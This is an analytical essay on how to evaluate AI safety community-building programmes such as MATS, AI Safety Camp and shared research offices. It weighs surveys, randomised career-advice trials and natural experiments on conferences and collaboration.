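Researchers can't judge existential-risk work by its outcomes, as they usually can with a medical treatment, because there is only one world and a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Suppose a field's work cut the chance of a catastrophe this century from 10 percent to 5. Humanity would probably survive with or without the work, so its survival would be almost no evidence that the work had helped. Researchers can study smaller events, such as local outbreaks or minor accidents with AI systems, but they then have to assume that whatever prevents small disasters also prevents very large ones. This may be wrong, since an engineered pandemic may behave quite differently from a natural outbreak.

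Impact is also concentrated in a few people or papers. Imagine a fellowship with 100 fellows, of whom 99 write papers that receive 5 citations each and one writes a paper that receives 5,000. The average is about 55, which describes none of them, and without that one fellow it would be 5. Cortes and Lawrence dealt with this by taking logarithms, which makes the step from 10 citations to 100 count the same as the step from 100 to 1,000. This steadies the statistics but gives less weight to exceptional successes, which may be the reason for running the fellowship. (A study that wants to count such successes directly needs a great many participants.)

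Citations also take years to accumulate. Cortes and Lawrence waited seven, which is too long for a funder who expects very powerful AI sooner than that. One substitute is forecasts. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors judged that 77 percent of the scholars they evaluated could achieve a paper at a top conference within a year, and that 16 percent could found an AI safety organisation. These figures were available as soon as the programme ended, but they are opinions about ability from people who had spent months helping the scholars. They would be much more informative if someone checked a year later how many of the 77 percent had produced such a paper.

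The most difficult obstacle is that experts disagree about whether some of the best-known work helped at all. The usual example is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. Safety researchers helped to develop the technique, which made chatbots more helpful and less likely to give harmful answers. Some experts regard it as real progress towards AI that does what people want. Others think it mainly turned language models into a product, which brought in money and sped up the development of more dangerous systems. If a programme's alumni had invented the technique, these experts would disagree about whether the programme had done more good than harm.

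The comments on Kidd's essay contain a broader version of this dispute. One commenter doubted that progress on safety would be any different if the people doing applied safety work at AI companies had never worked there, citing as evidence their claim that Kimi K2, an openly available Chinese model, is about as aligned as Anthropic's models. Kidd replied that he doesn't think Anthropic's safety work has zero value. Averaging a panel's ratings can't settle this disagreement. If half the panel rates a paper +10 for its effect on the risk and the other half rates it −10, the average is zero, which nobody on the panel believes, so a study should publish the spread of ratings as well.

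### What the MATS selection data show

MATS (2026), a set of web pages dated 10 May 2026, analyses how the fellowship chose its fellows and how they did afterwards. The pages are unsigned, and MATS doesn't seem to have confirmed their findings publicly. *Summer 2026*, on MATS's own website, gives the same cohort size of 120 fellows and also describes admission in several stages. The findings deserve some caution, but they show how these measures work in practice.

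MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* analyzes the scores of applicants to three recent cohorts on a standard coding test. A randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 70 to 78 percent of the time. Among the fellows, however, test scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 in the three cohorts). The analysis treats this as strong evidence against using the test for selection.

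That conclusion is too confident. Mentors only rate people who got in, so nobody knows how the applicants with the worst scores would have done. People who got in despite a poor score probably had some other strength, which would hide any benefit of coding skill among the fellows. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant who was admitted in the autumn 2026 round, which used a different kind of coding test, despite scoring 435 out of 600, apparently near the bottom of the range. The applicant had written two mathematics papers and thought an essay was the main reason for the interview. With only 57 to 71 fellows in each comparison, each correlation could also be wrong by 0.2 or more.

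In *A Critical Disconnect*, Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues found a similar lack of correlation between selection factors and the later performance of new doctors in emergency medicine, and they too could only observe people who had been chosen. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that a student group at Yale avoided this problem by admitting everyone it interviewed, after two years without evidence that interview scores predicted later engagement. The group could then compare people with low and high scores directly.

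Other parts of the application predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better than the coding test did. According to the overview of the MATS data, application features explain at most about 25 percent of the variation in these ratings, but the table in MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* gives 8, 34 and 26 percent for the three cohorts. These figures are probably too high, because the two later models seem to use about nine features each for only 67 and 55 fellows. In groups that small, nine columns of random numbers would explain about 14 to 17 percent of the variation by chance.

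MATS mentors rated each fellow on subject skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single underlying factor accounted for 60 to 69 percent of the variation across all four ratings. The analysis calls this a halo effect, where a good general impression raises every rating, but it may also be that able fellows tend to be good at everything. Having two mentors rate the same fellow separately would help to distinguish these explanations, because one mentor's general impression can't inflate the other's ratings.

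A different group of experts scored the research plans that fellows wrote during the programme. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, these scores correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06), and hardly at all with whether the fellow later published. Publication is also a flawed check because it takes time. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* lists at least one paper for 31 of 33 alumni in a cohort with about two years to publish, and for 12 of 87 in one with about six months. Comparing these cohorts without accounting for the difference in time would make the fellowship appear to have declined sharply.

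Kidd and a commenter on his essay disagreed about whether MATS fellows are getting better. Kidd wrote that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently risen. The commenter found it obvious that the typical fellow had got worse, and complained that half of them could hardly explain why AI might be an existential risk. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, but this supports neither claim, since mentors may judge each cohort by the standard of the last. The mentors also change. The commenter suspected that newer ones cared mostly about machine learning skill, and Kidd agreed that more of them now put research execution ahead of strategic knowledge, which he considers a good thing. More ratings from the same mentors would not settle the disagreement, because it is partly about what makes a good fellow.

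### A short set of measures

A study could begin with the measures below and collect them in the same way from participants and a comparison group. Expert raters should not see authors' names. *Publishing Without Journals* cites an experiment in which reviewers who could see the names favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions. A study can also easily record paper counts and citations, but a funder who pays for them will probably get papers with less substance.

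| Measure | Known bias |
|---|---|
| Advice links that both people confirm, before the programme and a year after | Favours sociable people and those who live near a hub; more advice isn't always better advice |
| Gap between signed and anonymous answers to the same questions | Looks healthy if members distrust the anonymity or already agree on everything |
| Share still doing relevant work after two years, with reasons for leaving | Counts a sensible decision to leave as a loss; the people who don't reply have probably left |
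| Ratings of each person's best recent work by several judges, including some from outside the field | Favours polished writing and the judges' shared tastes; leaves out confidential work |
| Documented use of a result by a company, government or other research group | Favours work that is cheap or profitable to adopt, and people who already have contacts there |

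## What have evaluations of existing programmes found?

Most published evaluations rely on participants' reports of what a programme did for them. A 2026 audit of 17 AI safety talent programmes found none that had published results for a comparison group. The closest to proper trials come from animal advocacy, where one organisation randomly chose which applicants got career advice. Nearly all the evidence concerns careers. The few studies of research rely on publication counts or on people's opinions of whether their own work improved.

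### People who are already in the field

In 2023 Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team asked 329 people to list the four influences that had mattered most to their careers, without suggesting any answers. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came up most often (82 people, or 25 percent), followed by 80,000 Hours (66, or 20 percent) and the Effective Altruism Global conferences, including their regional versions (38, or 12 percent). Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing had 37 mentions.

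The 60 percent is the share of respondents who named a funded programme, not the programmes' share of the credit. If each of those respondents named one funded programme and three other influences, such as a partner or their own curiosity, the funded programmes would make up only 15 percent of the influences named.

A bigger problem is that the team surveyed only people who were already in the field or seemed likely to join it. Suppose 10,000 students are interested in AI risk and 100 of them end up working on it, 25 of whom belonged to a university group. If 1,000 of the 10,000 students were members, then 2.5 percent of members entered the field, compared with 0.8 percent of the others, so members were three times as likely to enter. If 2,500 were members, the rate was 1 percent in both groups. A survey of the 100 would find that 25 percent had been members in either case, because it leaves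 out the 9,900 who did something else. Even a threefold gap would probably be partly a selection effect, since the keenest students are the most likely to join a group.

The team's choice of respondents may also have favoured its grantees. It surveyed employees of AI companies, staff of organisations it considered important, and early-career people who seemed promising. If it had met many of them through programmes it funds, the 60 percent figure partly reflects whom the team already knew. But the survey probably understates the role of newer programmes. Only six people named MATS, which had run just a few small cohorts by then.

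Bergal takes the survey as evidence that deliberate efforts can reliably change careers. It is some evidence for that, because a figure near zero would have strongly suggested that the funder's efforts had failed. But it doesn't show how many of the 329 would be working elsewhere if the funder had spent its money on something else.

### Two randomised trials of career advice

Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work that benefits animals, tested two services that many effective altruism organisations also offer: a one-hour advice call, like those given by 80,000 Hours, and a nine-week online course that ended with help in writing a career plan. For each service, it invited a randomly chosen half of the applicants and emailed the rest to apologise that there was no place for them.

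| | Advice call | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Invited | 68 | 161 |
| Took part | 62 had the call | 120 did at least a tenth of the course; 42 finished it |
| Not invited | 66 | 160 |

Six months after applying, people in both halves answered questions about their attitudes, career plans and other changes they had made. The organisation had published its analysis plan beforehand, so it couldn't choose the most flattering comparison afterwards. It compared everyone invited to the course, including those who never started it, with everyone not invited. This makes the course look weaker than if only the 42 people who finished it were counted, but those 42 were probably the most determined applicants and might have done well anyway.

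Neither service seemed to change attitudes. The other results mostly favoured the invited applicants, although the difference in career plans after the advice calls wasn't statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced one as large. Animal Advocacy Careers read the results as tentative evidence that both services helped. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, but none was significant.

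The trials were small, so this is weaker evidence against the services than it sounds. Even if every applicant had replied, the trial of the calls would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the calls moved the average invited person ahead of about 69 percent of the control group. For the course, the figure is about 62 percent. An hour's conversation could be well worthwhile with a much smaller effect than that, and these trials would probably have missed it.

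Many applicants also didn't answer the later survey, and more of them were in the control group, which undoes some of the benefit of randomising. Suppose a trial invites 100 people to use the service and keeps another 100 as a control group. Eighty of the invited people reply, and 40 of them have changed their plans. Sixty of the control group reply, and 24 of them have changed theirs. The rates are 50 and 40 percent, so the service seems to add ten points. But about 20 of the invited people may have replied only because they were invited, and similar people in the control group didn't reply. A fair comparison would leave those 20 out, but we don't know who they are. If all 20 had changed their plans, the invited rate without them would be 20 out of 60, or 33 percent. If none had, it would be 40 out of 60, or 67 percent. The effect could therefore be anywhere from minus 7 to plus 27 points.

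A commenter who had helped with the study thought this problem was so serious that he wasn't confident the services had any effect. He recalled that respondents in the two halves differed even in things that neither a call nor a course could have changed, which suggests that different sorts of people had dropped out of each half.

The organisation also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn, between seven and a half and thirteen months after they applied. Nobody had to answer a survey, so this avoided the dropout problem and left less room for politeness about a free service to bias the results. Animal Advocacy Careers found these results promising too, but warned that judging whether a job change was an improvement is subjective, and that many people take longer than a year to act on a plan. The commenter suggested having outsiders judge the job changes without knowing which half each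 person was in.

It is even less certain which of the two services is more cost-effective. The calls took about 3.5 times as much staff time per applicant as the course, including time spent finding applicants, and the organisation guessed that the course was slightly more cost-effective. But applicants for the calls already knew more about effective altruism, so the trials tested the two services on different kinds of people.

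For existential risk, the trials provide modest evidence that advice can change a person's plans, but no evidence on whether that person then does good research. They also show that a small organisation can turn away half its applicants at random and publish the results, including a reanalysis that weakened its own conclusions.

### Future Academy and its rejected applicants

Future Academy was a free six-month programme, run from October 2022 to April 2023, for students and young professionals who were mostly new to effective altruism. It included four weekend retreats, coaching, and a mentored project. For Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective*, the organisers surveyed the 30 best applicants they had turned down, excluding those already deeply involved in effective altruism. Fourteen replied, each in return for a $20 gift card.

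The organisers gave everyone a score for the good they expected the person's career to do. Most people scored 0, 1 or 2. A score of 10 meant roughly that someone was doing junior work on a priority problem, or had more than a one-in-ten chance of becoming far more valuable than that. For the fellows they then estimated the programme's own contribution:

credit = (score after − score before) × share of the change due to the programme

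A fellow who rose from 2 to 10, with 10 percent of the change due to the programme, would add 0.8 points to the programme's credit. The total credit was 22.8 points, and about four fellows accounted for most of it. The programme cost $229,726, or about $11,000 per fellow. The credit total depends on the share of each change attributed to the programme, which the fellows and the organisers guessed between them.

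Impact Academy compared its fellows with rejected applicants. The fellows ended with 79 points in total. Impact Academy scaled up the total for 14 rejected applicants to match its 21 remaining fellows and got 46.5 points, about 40 percent less. However, the 79 points include scores for 25 people, apparently including four who had dropped out. Those who started the programme averaged about 3.2 points each, and the rejected applicants averaged 2.1, about a third less.

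This gap depends on very few people. Five of the 25 scored 10, compared with two of the 14 rejected applicants. If a third rejected applicant had scored 10, more than half the gap would disappear. The two groups probably differed from the start, because the organisers chose whom to accept, but they didn't score the rejected applicants then, so we can't tell how much of the gap was already there.

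The organisers also knew far more about the fellows, with whom they had spent six months, than about the rejected applicants. They judged the rejected applicants from short survey answers and looked up only four of them on LinkedIn. They assumed that the other ten were evenly split between scores of 0 and 1. A rejected applicant who had started something impressive but described it badly would have got a low score. The organisers admit that they are "obviously biased" and would have liked somebody else to do the comparison.

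Of the Future Academy fellows, 92 percent said they had changed their career strategy and expected to do more good as a result. But 71 percent of the rejected applicants said the same, and most of them had done nothing similar to Future Academy in the meantime. A survey of the fellows alone would have made the programme look much more successful. Perhaps ambitious people in their early twenties often change their plans and tend to believe that the new plan is better.

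Fellows also said the programme had given them an average of 14.2 more people they could ask for good advice or a favour. Rejected applicants said they had gained 3.2 through whatever they did instead. Evidence about community quality rarely includes a comparison group, as this does. But some of the gap is to be expected, since anyone who spends four weekends with twenty other fellows, plus mentors and coaches, will leave with more acquaintances. We'd like to know how many of these people the fellows had asked for advice a year later, and whether the advice was good.

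Closer contact also had drawbacks. Only one fellow reported a negative effect when asked about it in the survey, but three reported difficult experiences with an organiser who had pushed effective altruist ideas too hard, and said this had made them less inclined to engage with that community. Most of this was missing from the answers to the survey question.

### What MATS alumni report about their research

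The MATS surveys come closer to measuring research itself. In 2024 MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes what they had done since, and 72 (46 percent) replied. Of those who replied, 68 percent had published alignment research during or after the fellowship, most commonly as a LessWrong post. Seventy-eight percent were working on alignment, in a job or independently, and one respondent was working on AI capabilities.

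The survey's 46 percent response rate implies about 157 alumni, at least 49 of whom had published. The true share could be anywhere from 31 percent, if none of the 85 who didn't reply had published, to 85 percent, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left research have less reason to fill in a survey about it, so the true share is probably below the 68 percent found among respondents.

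MATS also asked what the fellowship had contributed, and 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. Those words cover a wide range of probabilities. MATS would be responsible for about 16 percent of the publications if every such answer meant a 20 percent chance that the publication depended on the fellowship, and for about 62 percent if every one meant an 80 percent chance. Ten percent said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 percent said by one to six months.

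Only 8 percent said that MATS had made the quality of their publication "much higher". This figure counts only the strongest answer, and nobody but the alumni rated the papers. Still, it is one of very few figures from any programme about the quality of research rather than whether it happened. The alumni seem to have credited MATS mostly with making their work possible, and much less often with making it good.

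In the same survey, 63 percent of respondents had met a research collaborator through MATS, and 15 percent had made no useful connection of the kinds listed. Eighty-two percent of alumni called their peers the most valuable part of the fellowship or a significant part of its value, compared with 72 percent for mentorship. One wrote that researchers they met there now ask them for comments on drafts. Another, who described working as an independent researcher as lonely, said the connections had made a real difference. These answers fit the idea that a community helps by improving criticism and keeping people going, but they can't show that the drafts improved.

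MATS also invited complaints. One respondent said the experience had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement. A machine learning engineer thought they would plausibly have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Thirty percent of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend, although summer 2023 fellows received $4,800 a month. This may show how much they valued the fellowship, but it also suggests that many were determined enough to find another way into the field.

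A second survey drew 123 replies in the third quarter of 2025, when MATS was much larger. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* counts 446 fellows over four years, so if all of them received the survey, fewer than three in ten answered. MATS breaks down the results by cohort for 106 of the respondents. The cohort figures add up to about 68 respondents who reported a publication since the fellowship and about 35 who reported a paper at a leading conference.

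The data on employers are hard to believe. In one cohort, 94 percent reportedly worked for an AI safety organisation and 100 percent for one of the companies building the most advanced AI. Someone on a company's safety team might count as both, but it is unlikely that nearly a whole cohort would. The most likely explanation is a mistake in categorising the answers, and the figures are best ignored until MATS corrects or explains them.

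Alumni in the MATS survey mentioned research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times and professional connections 24 times. The gap between the first two is too small to mean anything, but the counts don't support MATS's conclusion that alumni credit connections and a stronger CV more often than skill. If alumni are right about themselves, the fellowship helps by training people at least as much as by introducing them to one another. MATS sensibly notes that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply, and that the results are best read as an upper limit on what it achieves.

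MATS's public totals avoid the problem of missing replies, because anyone can count papers. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations, and an h-index of 37, meaning that 37 papers have at least 37 citations each. That is a respectable record for a training programme, but fellows write many of these papers with experienced mentors from places such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who would have published something that summer anyway. Nobody seems to have tried a counterfactual count, which would subtract the papers that mentors didn't write because they were supervising and the papers that fellows would have written elsewhere.

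### How many new researchers does a camp produce?

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project for some weeks, usually online and part-time. Its organisers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 to evaluate it. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the evaluation, disclose that Arb's two directors had attended the camp and have friends in its community, and that the organisers commented on a draft.

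They started with a model borrowed from economists who study growth:

field productivity = researchers × effort × productivity per researcher × allocation

Effort means how hard people work, for instance in hours per week. Allocation measures how well the field assigns people to projects, from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. A camp could affect all four factors. It might teach better research habits, give participants the company and inspiration to work longer hours, or show funders who is good at what. Holton and Yagudin focus on the number of researchers for two reasons. A short camp probably can't change the other three factors for long, and only the number of researchers can keep growing without limit, because there are only so many hours in a day and allocation can't exceed 1.

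The second reason matters for a field over a century but very little for one camp. By the evaluation's estimate, the camp adds five to ten researchers a year, which is an increase of 0.5 to 1 percent in a field of 1,000 people. Improving allocation from 0.50 to 0.505 would also add 1 percent, and allocation at that level is far below its limit. The factors the evaluation set aside could therefore matter as much as the one it measured. The evaluation openly says that it set them aside mainly because they are hard to measure, but this means that its result excludes the community's effect on the quality of research without examining it.

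To estimate the number of new researchers, they traced 101 people who attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all held online. Twenty-one had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project. Some of the 21 already had research experience in AI or a related field and might well have started publishing anyway. Excluding them left eight people, or 7.9 percent of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

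The evaluators also surveyed participants from all the camps, and 24 of about 249 replied. Four of the 24 said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. That is 17 percent of respondents, but only 1.6 percent of all participants if the camp was pivotal for nobody else. After weighing these figures, the evaluators estimated, with 70 percent confidence, that the share of participants for whom the camp was pivotal was 5 to 10 percent.

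The evaluation of the camp had no comparison group. The people who judged whether the camp had changed the careers of eight individuals could see what each person did afterwards, but not what they would have done without it. The evaluation notes that participants were already interested in AI safety when they applied. It does not assess the quality of anyone's research.

If the camp has a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year and about 100 participants, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000. The evaluators' middle estimates were $12,000 and $30,000. They compared these with about $53,000 for a year's training grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals working on these risks, and about $80,000 for a year of an existing researcher's work. The camp looks cheap on these figures, although someone who has just published for the first time still needs a salary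 and, usually, a mentor.

An exchange in the comments shows how much such estimates depend on their assumptions. One of the evaluators calculated that a million dollars would buy about 333 researcher-years if each new researcher from the camp cost $30,000 to produce and contributed ten good years. Another commenter pointed out that in a model used elsewhere in the field, each year of research is worth 20 percent less than the year before, because early work matters more if powerful AI is coming soon. Ten years of work would then count as about four and a half. When the evaluator applied this discount and also assumed that only half of the newcomers become research scientists, giving the others no weight, the estimate fell to about 75. A delay of three years before people start useful work would halve it again.

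Ryan Kidd, replying for MATS, objected to counting converts. He thinks MATS mainly helps people who would have entered the field anyway become competent researchers much sooner. In his view, its participants should be compared with junior researchers who get a grant, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answers their emails. He also thinks mentorship is scarcer than money, and that programmes such as the camp help by giving people their first experience of leading research. One of the camp's organisers agreed with him about MATS but said his comparison was wrong for the camp, which takes people at all stages and relies on less experienced project leaders.

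People often attend several programmes, and each programme can claim them. The list of jobs held by the camp's alumni includes two founders of Apollo Research, but Hobbhahn credits MATS with Apollo's existence. Both programmes could be right. Suppose someone attended a camp and a fellowship, and would not have become a researcher if either had been missing. Each programme then has a counterfactual effect of one researcher, so a funder who added up the two evaluations would count that person twice. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, would give each programme half. Kidd mentioned it but thought it hard to apply, since one would have to know what each person would have done with every possible combination of programmes.

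Other programmes have tracked participants' careers with even weaker comparisons. BlueDot Impact judged from application forms and CVs that 18 of the 342 people it accepted for its 2022 alignment course were already working on AI safety. It later searched their online profiles to count how many had started doing so. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the course's effect from other reasons for entering the field, which was growing quickly and in which these people had already shown an interest. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 alumni of several fellowships but includes only those who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. Alumni who moved into unrelated careers may well have deleted the mention, which would make the share working in AI safety look too high.

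ML4Good runs free residential bootcamps for about 20 people at a time. It lists the UK AI Safety Institute, the European Commission and MATS among the places its alumni have gone, but the list doesn't show how many went there or whether the bootcamp had anything to do with it. ML4Good could get better evidence fairly easily. It interviews around 40 candidates for each bootcamp and selects about half, so it could compare participants with the candidates it interviewed but didn't select. Each bootcamp costs about €30,000, or €1,500 per participant, so tracing the other 20 would add little to the cost.

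### The Lightcone offices

Shared offices are meant to help research by putting people who already work in the field near one another. Lightcone Infrastructure opened one in Berkeley in August 2021 and closed it in March 2023. It cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors' time. Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people had used it, including guests and people who came to parties. Keycard records show how many members came in each week, but not whether they got any work done or whom they talked to.

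Ben, who helped run the office, wrote in a message to members about the closure that few new projects had come from collaborations there, except between people who already had a long history together. He had hoped members would help one another become exceptional, but thought they mostly hadn't. He named some exceptions, including a series of mathematics talks and the teams working on shard theory, a theory of how values form in people and AI systems.

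This is only one person's impression, and he didn't count the projects. But it deserves some weight, because people who have spent a year and a half building something rarely understate what it achieved. One of the main reasons for having a shared office is to get people working together who would not otherwise have met. If Ben is right, most of the collaborations came from existing friendships, and many of those friends might have worked together without an office.

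However, he may have missed a lot, since he complained that running two sites made it hard to spend enough time in the office to know what was going on. Before announcing the closure, he interviewed the leaders of three organisations based there and 13 other members, and learned of several benefits he hadn't known about. An office can also help people without leading to a joint project, for example by letting them get criticism faster.

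Oliver Habryka decided to close the office mainly because of doubts about the community around it, rather than because of collaboration. He had believed that the office was valuable only if that community was roughly on track to solve important problems, and he had been losing faith in that for some time. His doubts grew much stronger when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX had been a major funder of effective altruism, and its leaders turned out to have committed fraud. He also shared the worry that the community had helped to start the leading AI companies. On that view, the office could have done harm even if it made everyone in it more productive.

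Habryka also reported that many alignment researchers found it hard to think clearly in that social environment, and that some felt they had better thoughts after leaving Berkeley or distancing themselves from the centre of the community. He didn't know whether their work had improved. One could test this by having outside judges compare what the same researchers wrote before and after they left, without telling the judges which was which. But any improvement might be due to greater experience, and some researchers may leave because they already have a promising idea.

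### What each evaluation tests

Community-building is meant to lower risk by improving research. These evaluations mostly cover the early steps in that process, and none follows a piece of research through to its use.

| Evaluation | What it measured | Comparison group | Link it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2023 survey | Main influences on people's careers | None | From programmes to joining the field |
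| Animal Advocacy Careers, two trials | Attitudes, career plans and jobs | Applicants turned away at random | From advice or a course to career changes |
| Impact Academy | Expected value of careers; people one could ask for advice | 14 of the 30 best rejected applicants | From a programme to connections and careers |
| MATS, 2024 survey | Publications, collaborators, and alumni's views of what MATS contributed | None | From a fellowship to connections and research |
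| MATS, 2025 survey | Publications, jobs, and alumni's views of how MATS helped | None | From a fellowship to careers and research |
| Holton and Yagudin | First publications after the camp | None; evaluators judged each case | From a camp to the number of researchers |
| BlueDot Impact | Work on AI safety before and after the course | None | From a course to joining the field |
| Lightcone | Office attendance and the organisers' impressions | None | From a shared office to collaboration |

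## What does the study of science show about colleagues, meetings and research output?

Existential-risk fields have little causal evidence about their own communities, but economists have collected some in other sciences. They use natural experiments, in which chance, bad weather or politics decided which researchers met, worked side by side or lost one another. Because the researchers didn't choose their circumstances, selection effects are less of a problem. The results suggest that meetings and shared buildings change who works with whom much more readily than how much anyone produces. Losing a mentor or close collaborator seems to do more damage than losing someone who only worked nearby.

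### Ninety minutes in a room at Harvard

In early 2012 Harvard Medical School offered up to fifteen grants of $50,000 for new medical uses of imaging technology, and applicants first had to attend an evening symposium. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, randomly assigned the 402 participants to breakout rooms. There were four rooms on each of three nights, with 28 to 43 people in each room. Half the people in a room stood beside posters of their ideas for 45 minutes while the other half walked round and talked to them, and then the two halves swapped. Everyone later received a booklet with all the posters and contact details. The main difference between pairs who shared a room and pairs who didn't was therefore that those who shared a room had 90 minutes to meet.

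About 0.28 percent of same-room pairs went on to apply for a grant together, compared with 0.16 percent of pairs from different rooms on the same night. That is an increase of about 75 percent, but the estimate is rough. Boudreau and colleagues give a range of 4 to 112 percent, and their simplest comparison passes only the weaker of the usual tests of significance. The absolute effect is also small. Nineteen same-room pairs applied together, and about eleven would have done so anyway, so sharing a room led to roughly eight new pairs, or one for every 50 people who attended.

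Even those eight may not be extra collaborations, because every application needed at least two people, and a researcher who met nobody suitable had to find a partner elsewhere. In two-thirds of the applications, only one applicant had been at the symposium. The experiment shows that sharing a room can change whom people apply with, but not that it makes them collaborate more. Reviewers scored the same-room applications no higher than the others. Boudreau and colleagues take no position on whether such events make scientists more productive, because scientists could use the time they spend mingling for other things.

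The extra pairs came mostly from people who worked in the same clinical area, such as two neurologists. Eleven of the 19 pairs who applied together from the same room shared an area, compared with 9 of the 33 pairs from different rooms. For people in different areas, sharing a room made no detectable difference, and standing at neighbouring posters didn't help anybody. Having written a paper together before was the strongest predictor of a joint application, with an association about a hundred times as large as the effect of sharing a room. This fits Ben's impression that most joint projects at the Lightcone office came from people who already had a long history together.

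### The same people six years later

Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, looked up what 306 of the participants published between 2013 and 2018. At the symposium, these people had worn electronic badges that recorded who stood face to face with whom. The average pair wrote 0.03 papers together in the six years, and sharing a room made no detectable difference. Lane and colleagues' estimates imply some variation between kinds of pair. The effects below are per pair over the six years.

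| Clinical areas of the two people | Share of pairs | Effect of sharing a room on joint papers | Effect on citations of each other's other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 12.6% | −0.13 | −0.40 |
| Partly overlapping | 1.9% | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| Different | 85.5% | +0.01 | −0.03 |

Lane and colleagues conclude that an encounter is most productive when two people know enough in common to understand each other but still have something to teach. They suggest that people in the same field may discover at such a meeting that they are rivals. Both ideas are plausible, but the evidence for the first is thin. Two people's areas can partly overlap only if at least one of them submitted a proposal that spanned two areas. Only about 4 percent of proposals did, which is about 13 people out of 306. One unusually productive partnership among them could account for much of the gain.

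The study's best-known figure is that pairs with partly overlapping interests who talked wrote 1.2 more papers together, but the range around this estimate is −0.2 to 2.6, which includes zero. Many pairs in the same room never spoke, so Lane and colleagues scaled up the differences between rooms to estimate the effect of an actual conversation. This made the effects on joint papers six to eight times as large. For people in the same field, the same method predicts that a pair who talked would cite each other −2.2 times, which is impossible. The conversations may well have had effects in these directions, but probably not this large.

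The six-year results also differ from the early ones. People in the same clinical area gained the most at first, when the outcome was a grant application due five weeks after the symposium. Over six years they wrote, if anything, fewer papers together than they would have otherwise. An organiser who stopped counting at the grant deadline would have concluded that people should be seated with others in their clinical area, which may have been a mistake. For the matching route, a count of new projects soon after a retreat is a poor guide to which introductions were worth making.

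Meeting also seems to have affected what people worked on. Of the same-room pairs, 21 percent published in journals on advanced imaging, the subject of the symposium, compared with 6 percent of other pairs. Lane and colleagues also compared the subject keywords that librarians attach to medical papers. When two people whose earlier work had a moderate number of keywords in common talked, each picked up about six new ones from the other's earlier work, roughly the number attached to a single paper. People with very similar or very different interests picked up hardly any. This is some of the best evidence for the exchange route because it shows ideas moving between people who never became co-authors, though it doesn't show that the borrowed ideas were good.

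### A conference that never took place

The American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on 30 August 2012, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. It had already published the programme, which named about 4,200 people. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin used the programme to look for collaborations between these people that the cancellation had prevented.

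Campos and colleagues followed 17,467 political scientists who appeared on the programmes of this meeting, or of a similar one in the American Midwest, between 2009 and 2012. They checked whether collaboration fell among the New Orleans participants relative to the Midwest participants, who had met as usual in April 2012. Comparing 2012 only with earlier years would not have been enough, because political scientists might have been changing their habits anyway. If collaboration fell by three points in the New Orleans group and by one in the Midwest group, for example, they would attribute two points of the fall to the hurricane.

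In an ordinary year, about 16 percent of participants later write something with another participant, not counting people they were already presenting a paper with. The cancellation reduced this by 2.4 percentage points, or about a sixth. A simpler count puts the loss at 76 pairings, or one for every 55 people on the programme. The Harvard symposium produced one for every 50. The two rates are probably similar by coincidence, since the Harvard study counts grant applications after a single evening and the other counts papers over two years. If a similar rate did apply to an AI safety conference with 300 participants, the conference would start about six collaborations.

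The missing collaborators mostly worked at different institutions, on related subjects. Holding the conference roughly doubled a participant's chance of later coauthoring with someone from the same broad theme. Being in the same session made no detectable difference. That is odd if collaborations begin with someone hearing a good talk, although people may also meet at the many other events of a four-day conference.

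The cancellation had no detectable effect on how many papers people published. Participants found fewer new co-authors through the conference but seem to have found others elsewhere. The best estimate is a loss of 0.03 papers per person over two years, but the margin of error includes a loss of about 0.1. Participants had been publishing about half a paper every two years, so we can't rule out that missing the conference reduced their output by a fifth. The study is therefore better evidence about who works with whom than about how much they publish.

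Some evidence suggests that the lost collaborations were better than the ones that replaced them. When people from the cancelled meeting published together, their papers appeared in journals ranked about five places lower, out of roughly 150, and were nine percentage points less likely to be in a top-quarter journal. Journal rank is a crude proxy for quality, but the difference is hard to attribute to the sort of people who attend conferences, since both groups had planned to attend one.

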